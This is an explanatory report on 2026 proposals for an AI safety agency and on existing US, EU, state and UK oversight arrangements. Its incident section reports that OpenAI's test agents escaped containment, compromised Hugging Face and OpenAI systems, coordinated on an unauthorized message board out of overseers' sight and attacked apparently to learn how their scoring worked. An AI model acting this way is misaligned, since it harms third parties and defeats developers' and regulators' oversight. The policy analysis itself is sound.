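# Proposals for an AI Safety Agency: Mandate, Access to Information and Staged Powers

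## What is an AI safety agency, and who proposes one?

An AI safety agency is a proposed public body that would oversee the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, much as other regulators oversee banks, aircraft or medicines. Some government bodies already do part of this work: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the European Union's AI Office. Most proposals that go further are American, date from 2026 and are not law. As of 4 December 2026, several bills and discussion drafts were circulating in Congress with no clear consensus on which ideas would survive, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

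This report uses "agency" broadly. Some authors want a new office inside a government department, some would enlarge an existing one, and at least one prefers a private body under federal supervision. These designs can be compared by what the agency is for, what information it may obtain, and what it may order.

Most proposals give the agency a narrow purpose. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control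 of its developer or user. Unfair hiring software and copyright disputes fall outside this purpose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by a Washington think tank, found similar thresholds in the state bills (50 to 100 deaths, or $1 billion) and a broader scope in Europe, where the rules also cover rights violations and large-scale manipulation. In the United States, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also covers manipulation.

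An agency can gain more information about AI models without gaining more power over them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most capable models before release, but would not let the testers block a release. ARI would let senior officials halt a model in an emergency.

### The basic concepts

A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They wrote "could" because nobody knows for certain what a new model can do until it has been tested, and duties that began only after someone had proved a danger would begin too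 late. They conceded that this definition is not precise enough for a regulator, and legislators have looked for a numerical measure.

The proposals mostly rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. A compute threshold is the number of simple arithmetical operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) above which legal duties apply. The FRONTIER Act sets it at 10<sup>26</sup>. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about four months to reach that number. ARI uses the same threshold and adds a spending test of at least $100 million on training in the past year. A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains a model above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act also classifies developers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the preceding three years. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent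 at least $1 billion, and a "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, but compute is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, a model trained with less compute may match today's best, so ARI would require the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. The FRONTIER Act as introduced lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained below it would not be covered until Congress amended the law. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes to identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks instead of by compute. Benchmarks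 measure capability more directly, but they can only be used once there is a model to test.

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model for a small fraction of what training cost, and no one can recall the copy. Anderljung and colleagues cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and shared with researchers on application. Within a week, users had posted its weights on several websites. Nearly all the laws and proposals that CSIS compared call for developers to protect their weights, and an agency that held weights itself would have to protect them too.

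A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. For instance, a framework might commit the company to hold back a model that does too well on a test of weapons knowledge until certain safeguards work. Requiring a framework is the most widely agreed idea in the field. CSIS compared nine texts (six American state bills, the EU's code of practice, a set of company commitments made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal by the developer Anthropic) and found that all nine include a framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted versions of these requirements. ARI objects that their statutes do not guarantee an adequate framework and that developers can rewrite their own commitments at will. An agency would judge whether the frameworks are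 adequate.

Laws and bills also require developers to report critical safety incidents, each with its own definition. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including theft or tampering; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke deception.

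### The information problem

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, keep the logs, and choose which results to release. Branch (2026) objects in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that under voluntary rules the same companies also decide how to disclose incidents and what information reaches government officials. OpenAI concedes much of this in its blueprint, which describes policymakers as having limited visibility into recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI development, and into whether safeguards are keeping pace with it.

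Rules that take effect only when a company releases a model widen the gap, because they don't cover what the model does before then. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers use models internally and test them on a small scale before wide release, and may never intend to release some of them. By August 2026, ARI had written that there was already evidence of internal models reaching dangerous capability thresholds before any of them were available to the public. The bills cover internal use unevenly. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use, but it still requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally.

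Developers also do not fully know what their models can do, a problem that a disclosure law alone would not fix. Anderljung and colleagues called this the unexpected capabilities problem. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation and data, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly (the paper notes that researchers dispute this), and users keep finding new ones after release, sometimes simply by telling the model to reason step by step. An agency that received every document a developer possessed could still miss a dangerous skill, which is an argument for letting it run its own tests. It is also an argument for expert staff, since a regulator that cannot interpret what it receives will rely on the companies to interpret it.

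### From a Senate hearing to the bills of 2026

The idea first received wide public attention on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored licensing for powerful models. One senator suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a template, which Altman called "a great analogy". Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of the industry, preferred the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM was less enthusiastic and pointed out that existing law already holds companies liable for much of what their AI does.

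The idea also drew objections from the first day. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, a hostile opinion piece, argued that the nuclear regulator had nearly killed its industry and that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to reach a patient. (That figure includes laboratory research, so it is a poor guide to how long the FDA's own review takes.) Marcus himself warned of regulatory capture, in which a few big companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Altman thought the small number of companies was an advantage because the agency would have few to watch.

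*Frontier AI Regulation* turned the idea into a program later that year. Its 24 authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, named three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting duties that give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to make developers comply. The compliance mechanisms ranged from voluntary certification to fines to a license for releasing a model, and possibly another for developing one. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023, and declined to say which agency should do the work. ARI's 2026 blueprint has nearly the same building blocks: standards, assurance and transparency.

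The federal government then moved away from regulation. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation", and in December an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. According to CSIS, the states kept legislating, but only the modest bills that mirrored what companies already did were passed. This started the dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which now affects every federal proposal.

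The administration's attitude shifted again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The White House considered requiring government review of models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary version. Proposals followed quickly. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. Two days later, a bipartisan House group released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) issued its Advanced AI Framework the same month. Hassabis's essay followed on 14 July (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported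 that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous ones.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the later bills cite this incident. OpenAI had been running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network. The main driver was a research model that existed only inside the company.

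MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarizes the findings of three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had done. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found an unauthorized message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the system that scored their performance worked. Agents had been using such boards since May, but the assessment focused on one week in July. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, complained that the assessors could not query the internal model, which took part in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted many details about it.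 This is a clear example of the information problem, because even outsiders invited in after the attack could not examine the model that mattered most.

The breach added urgency and prompted some new bills, but other proposals came first. Although the FRONTIER Act reached the House on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* traces its text to one part of the June draft. The OpenAI and Hassabis proposals were also earlier. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach when they introduced a bill requiring developers to keep a "kill switch" for their models, as FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported. Representative Lori Trahan pressed for the FRONTIER Act after Anthropic disclosed three escapes of its own. ARI presented its August blueprint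 as a response to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In September, two more House members announced a bill on rogue agents and named Hugging Face as the reason, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported it on the 16th. The company's head of federal affairs described the bill as a translation of the June framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices (quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei published a separate outline of legislation on 30 November, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes.

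The FRONTIER Act is the furthest along of the 2026 texts, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists it as pending in committee. Older proposals include a bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senator who chaired the 2023 hearing. Others come from three private groups that want controls well beyond testing: the campaign organizations ControlAI and PauseAI, and the California-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

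| Proposal | Author | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with cosponsors | July 2026 | House bill, in committee (LegiScan) |
| ARI blueprint | ARI | August 2026 | Policy paper |
| OpenAI blueprint | OpenAI | 2 June 2026 | Company policy paper |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Reported 16 October 2026 (CNA) | Unintroduced draft |
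| Standards body | Hassabis | 14 July 2026 | Essay |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) | Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | September 2025 | Senate bill, not enacted |
| Licensing plan (in "A Narrow Path") | ControlAI | October 2024 | Policy paper |
| Treaty drafts | PauseAI; MIRI | November 2025 (MIRI's) | Private drafts that no state has adopted |

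## What can governments already see and order?

A new agency would join several existing arrangements. The European Union has a regulator with compulsory powers over frontier models, and three American states have passed laws that require developers to file reports. The US and British governments also have testing offices, but these see only what companies agree to show them.

### The European Union

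The EU's AI Act, already in force, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, wider powers over frontier models than any of the American laws described below. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025.

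The Office receives some information without asking for it. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks (roughly, risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Article 55 also requires these developers to document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Most of them have signed a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply.

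Under Article 91, the Office can also ask for technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

Article 92 lets the Office go beyond documents and evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for doing so. The Office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, in particular after the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert. In both cases, the Office must first consult the Board, on which the member states sit.

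The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through an API (the interface other software uses to query a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Article 92 does not mention model weights or training data. Its wording may be broad enough to include them, but a developer could contest that. With API access alone, the Commission could see how a model answers but learn little about how its developer trained it.

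Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to take specific measures against a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. None of these articles requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

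The duties that the Office supervises began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the meantime, it received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach twelve days before the enforcement powers began. The Commission still describes the dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases that the dialogues do not resolve.

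The breach has become the first serious test of those powers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the scientific panel. On the panel's advice, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of how people use their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Each company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November, KultureGeek reported.

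On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Four months after gaining the power to test models and restrict their sale, the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power, requesting information.

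Any formal case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market but not those still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this reading to end up in court. In Bloomberg's account, people familiar with the case suggest a third view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

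The choice of reading matters a great deal because an internal model was behind most of OpenAI's breach. On the lawyers' view, the Office has no authority over such a model. On the official's view, it has authority only after containment has failed, which is too late to check whether the containment was adequate. The third view gives the Office the broadest authority, and the duty to notify the Commission of a model still in development lends it some support. No court has ruled on the question.

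### The US federal government

Federal oversight of frontier models in the United States is voluntary. Its main text is Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot create new legal duties for companies without a statute behind it, and this one does not try to.

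The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and a framework for working with developers. The director of the NSA uses the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The framework lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

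The access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to those other partners. Public release may come much later. The order also provides for confidentiality and protection of the developer's intellectual property. It does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming, and it expressly rules out using the section to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

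The order covers a narrower range of dangers than most proposals for an agency. Its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

The government's reviews may also be less voluntary than they appear. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questions whether the government might use the timing of its reviews to impose soft mandates or extract concessions from developers. The firm adds that a classified threshold lets officials widen or narrow the review without public notice. A company that sells to the government, or hopes to, could find a request hard to refuse. An agency with published powers would at least make clear what officials may ask for and how a company can object.

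CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), plays only a small role in this scheme. The order requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. It signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It cannot demand a model, inspect a company or delay a release, so several proposals would strengthen it.

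The administration's next step relied even more on the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord is one page long, and the president described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

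The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. It will give an internal team the authority to check that the controls work, and will hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to do the same. An independent committee of its board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

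The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four commitments requires sending them to the government. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. Each of the six companies could therefore have a different auditor using a different standard, although the companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

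The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported January dates for control standards and board reviews, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the standards. These dates make the promises easier to check, but companies face no penalty for missing them. On 4 October, Trump also announced an interagency group and gave it 120 days to write a separate federal report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which should appear at about the same time as the standards.

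### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, only states have enacted statutes written specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

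All three state laws use a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and apply their heavier duties only to "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they set a de facto national standard, because the big developers operate in all three states and everywhere else.

Much of the disclosure these laws require is public. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new model, summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for a vague answer. Developers may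 redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 gives no state office a right to demand it.

Other documents go to the state in confidence. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with events such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services. Illinois uses its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, together with the attorney general.

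Developers normally send each of these offices a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are the states' only regular source of information about models that the public cannot yet use, and they are limited because the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. In California the developer can change the schedule by writing to the office, whereas in New York the office has to agree to the change.

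The offices also receive reports of critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The reporting form requires little more than the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

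The bigger weakness is the definition of a reportable incident. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control. Even if someone copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to tell anyone until a person was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries, would probably be reportable only as deception of the developer. That category has the same limits as in the FRONTIER Act, so a company would have ample room to argue that the attack did not qualify.

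The public will learn less than the state does. CalMatters (2025) reported that Californians cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, and that even legislators may receive them with trade secrets blacked out. California's first annual summary, with the details anonymized, is due in 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an annual independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, entitles the auditor to see unredacted material, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The audit covers whether the developer has followed the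 law and its own framework, so a company that followed a weak framework could pass. The state receives the report with the developer's redactions, so the auditor will know more about the company than the government does.

That audit and the Illinois duty to publish a framework begin in January 2028. Registration and whistleblower protection start a year earlier.

Whistleblowers give the state a source of information that the developer does not control. California protects employees who work on managing these risks if they give the attorney general or a federal authority evidence of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none.

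The states can order very little. None of the three laws lets an office test a model, enter a company's premises or hold back a release. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so its voluntary promises become enforceable once it publishes them. But it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

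New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement identifying its owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. In practice this is registration, because the laws don't let the office turn a developer away on safety grounds. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a valid statement.

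New York's office has the clearest authority of the three to expand what it requires of developers. It can write rules that add reporting requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident, without new legislation. But it could not give itself the power to inspect or to stop a model.

Under their state laws, California and New York may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for their own if it is roughly as strict or stricter, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois may do the same only if the federal rule also includes comparable audits. A new federal agency could therefore take over much of this reporting even if Congress never preempted the state laws.

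### The United Kingdom

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is not a regulator and has no statutory powers over developers. The British government founded it in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models and inform policy.

Developers give UK AISI access to their models by agreement, in some cases before release, and the agreement sets what its staff can examine. A willing company can offer far more than an American state could demand, such as a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. But UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, a document or an incident report, and it cannot fine anyone or delay a release. When its tests reveal a danger, it can tell the developer, advise ministers and publish its findings, but the company decides what to do with the model.

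| Arrangement | Legal status, December 2026 | What the government is told | What it may inspect | What it may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Statute; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notice of the most advanced models, serious incidents, documents on request | The model, through an API or other means, including source code | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
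| US Executive Order 14409 | Order to federal agencies; voluntary for companies | What developers choose to share | Covered models, for up to 30 days before release to other partners | Nothing |
| CAISI | Federal office working by agreement | What developers agree to share | Models, by agreement | Nothing |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | No reports required; auditors report to company boards | Nothing | Nothing |
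| California SB 53 | Statute in force | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk | Nothing | Nothing directly; the attorney general may sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries; ownership | Nothing | Registration, with fines of $1,000 a day; the attorney general may sue for up to $3 million per repeat violation |
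| Illinois SB 315 | Statute; takes effect in stages, 2027 and 2028 | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Nothing itself; a private auditor sees unredacted material | As in New York |
| UK AISI | Government body without statutory powers | What developers agree to share | Models, by agreement | Nothing |

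## Where would the agency sit, and who would pay for it?

An agency's mandate largely determines where it belongs and what it costs, because different mandates require different experts. An office that tests models for weapons knowledge needs biologists with security clearances, while an office that tracks lost jobs needs economists. Most of the American proposals call for a narrow mandate.

### What the agency would look for

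S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), has the narrowest mandate. Five senators, led by Mitt Romney, introduced it in December 2024 to set up an AI Safety Review Office for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill forbade the office from making developers test for anything else. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, covers nearly the same risks but omits nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. H.R. 9363, a House bill to write CAISI into law, adds threats to "economic security" (House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026)).

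Loss of control is a newer addition. The FRONTIER Act includes it in its definition of catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to also cover containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Hassabis proposes testing models for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

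| Proposal | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (Senate bill, December 2024) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | No | None, apart from a study of new risks every two years |
| H.R. 9363 (House bill, June 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Not named | Other threats to national or economic security |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | Serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight |
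| Hassabis's standards body (essay, July 2026) | Biological and "other high-risk domains" | Yes | Deception, evasion of safeguards | None named |
| American AI Security Act (House bill, November 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological | Yes | Not named | None named |

None of these texts lists automated AI research as a danger to test for, although Hassabis mentions "recursively self-improving systems" as a coming problem. They don't list manipulation either, so ARI's blueprint is unusual in including it.

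One argument for a narrow mandate is that an agency can measure weapons risks, at least roughly. S. 5616 required the office to establish a baseline of what a person could do toward building a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without the model, and then to measure how much the model added. A similar test of a model's effect on employment is hard to imagine, because that effect depends on what thousands of employers do with the model.

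Another argument against a general-purpose regulator is political. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that it would become a chokepoint for every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all press it to slow the technology down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open. He argues against any central regulator, but his argument is weaker against an office that may only ask about pathogens and hacking.

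In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, all former or current policy specialists, argue that the public will not trust a body that measures what companies and security agencies fear while nobody examines jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public interest organizations and protect a budget for assessing effects on people's rights.

Supporters of a narrow agency can answer that other bodies should do this work. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act took that approach. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Labor Department would have published employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and employers would have had to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. But the FRONTIER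 Act grew out of the part of the draft on frontier models and left out the labor provisions. A narrow mandate is reasonable if other bodies do the rest of the work, but Congress has not yet arranged for that.

### Four possible homes

In April 2024, a group of senators published a short proposal, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024), that set out four options for where the agency could sit.

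An interagency committee could follow the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks. The Commerce Department could use NIST, which specializes in measurement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The Energy Department has supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified nuclear information. Congress could also create a new agency, on the grounds that the risks do not fit neatly into any existing one. Under any of these options, the senators wanted AI scientists to do the work alongside specialists on loan from agencies that already handle biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security.

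S. 5616 combined two of these options. It put the new office in the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary with national security experience whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. It also required eight other federal bodies, including the Energy Department, the NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services, to each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay.

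Under the bill, before releasing a model, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The office could then take up to 90 days to review them, ask for more material, and prohibit the release if the safeguards were inadequate. The developer could request another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Because the bill defined deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, the office would never have reviewed a model that stayed inside the company, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

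The bill authorized $50 million in total, without setting an annual amount. An authorization only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, and often provides less. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

### How drafting decides capacity

Commerce has remained the favorite home, but three House texts from the summer of 2026 would give it very different offices.

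The House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363 on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the version dated 22 June, CAISI would stay inside NIST and be renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would have $20 million a year and could hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms, with pay capped at the vice president's salary. Testing would remain voluntary, the director would have no regulatory authority, and the whole section would expire after five years. The text does let the secretary study whether the center should become a separate agency within the department.

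It also contains a clause that could obstruct any plan to start with testing and add powers later. Federal, state, local and tribal governments could not regulate a company's related activities using information the company gave the center. The clause would encourage companies to be candid, but if a developer shared evidence of a dangerous flaw, then on a plain reading another agency could not rely on that evidence to order a fix.

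The more generous June discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, and let it charge large developers fees and pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. CAISI would also have licensed the private organizations that audit developers.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" that would test models for dangerous capabilities and for tendencies such as deception and power-seeking, fund safety research, and warn the president directly of emergencies. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. The memo estimates that it would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and another $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI's budget in mid-2025 was $10 million, about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

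Much of the setup cost is for security. Some tests require a model's full weights, so the office would have to host a copy, which would be a target for theft. The computing cluster could be small. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one large model in 2024. But the cluster would have to withstand an attack by a foreign state, and the memo warns that neither existing data centers nor the AI companies can yet do that.

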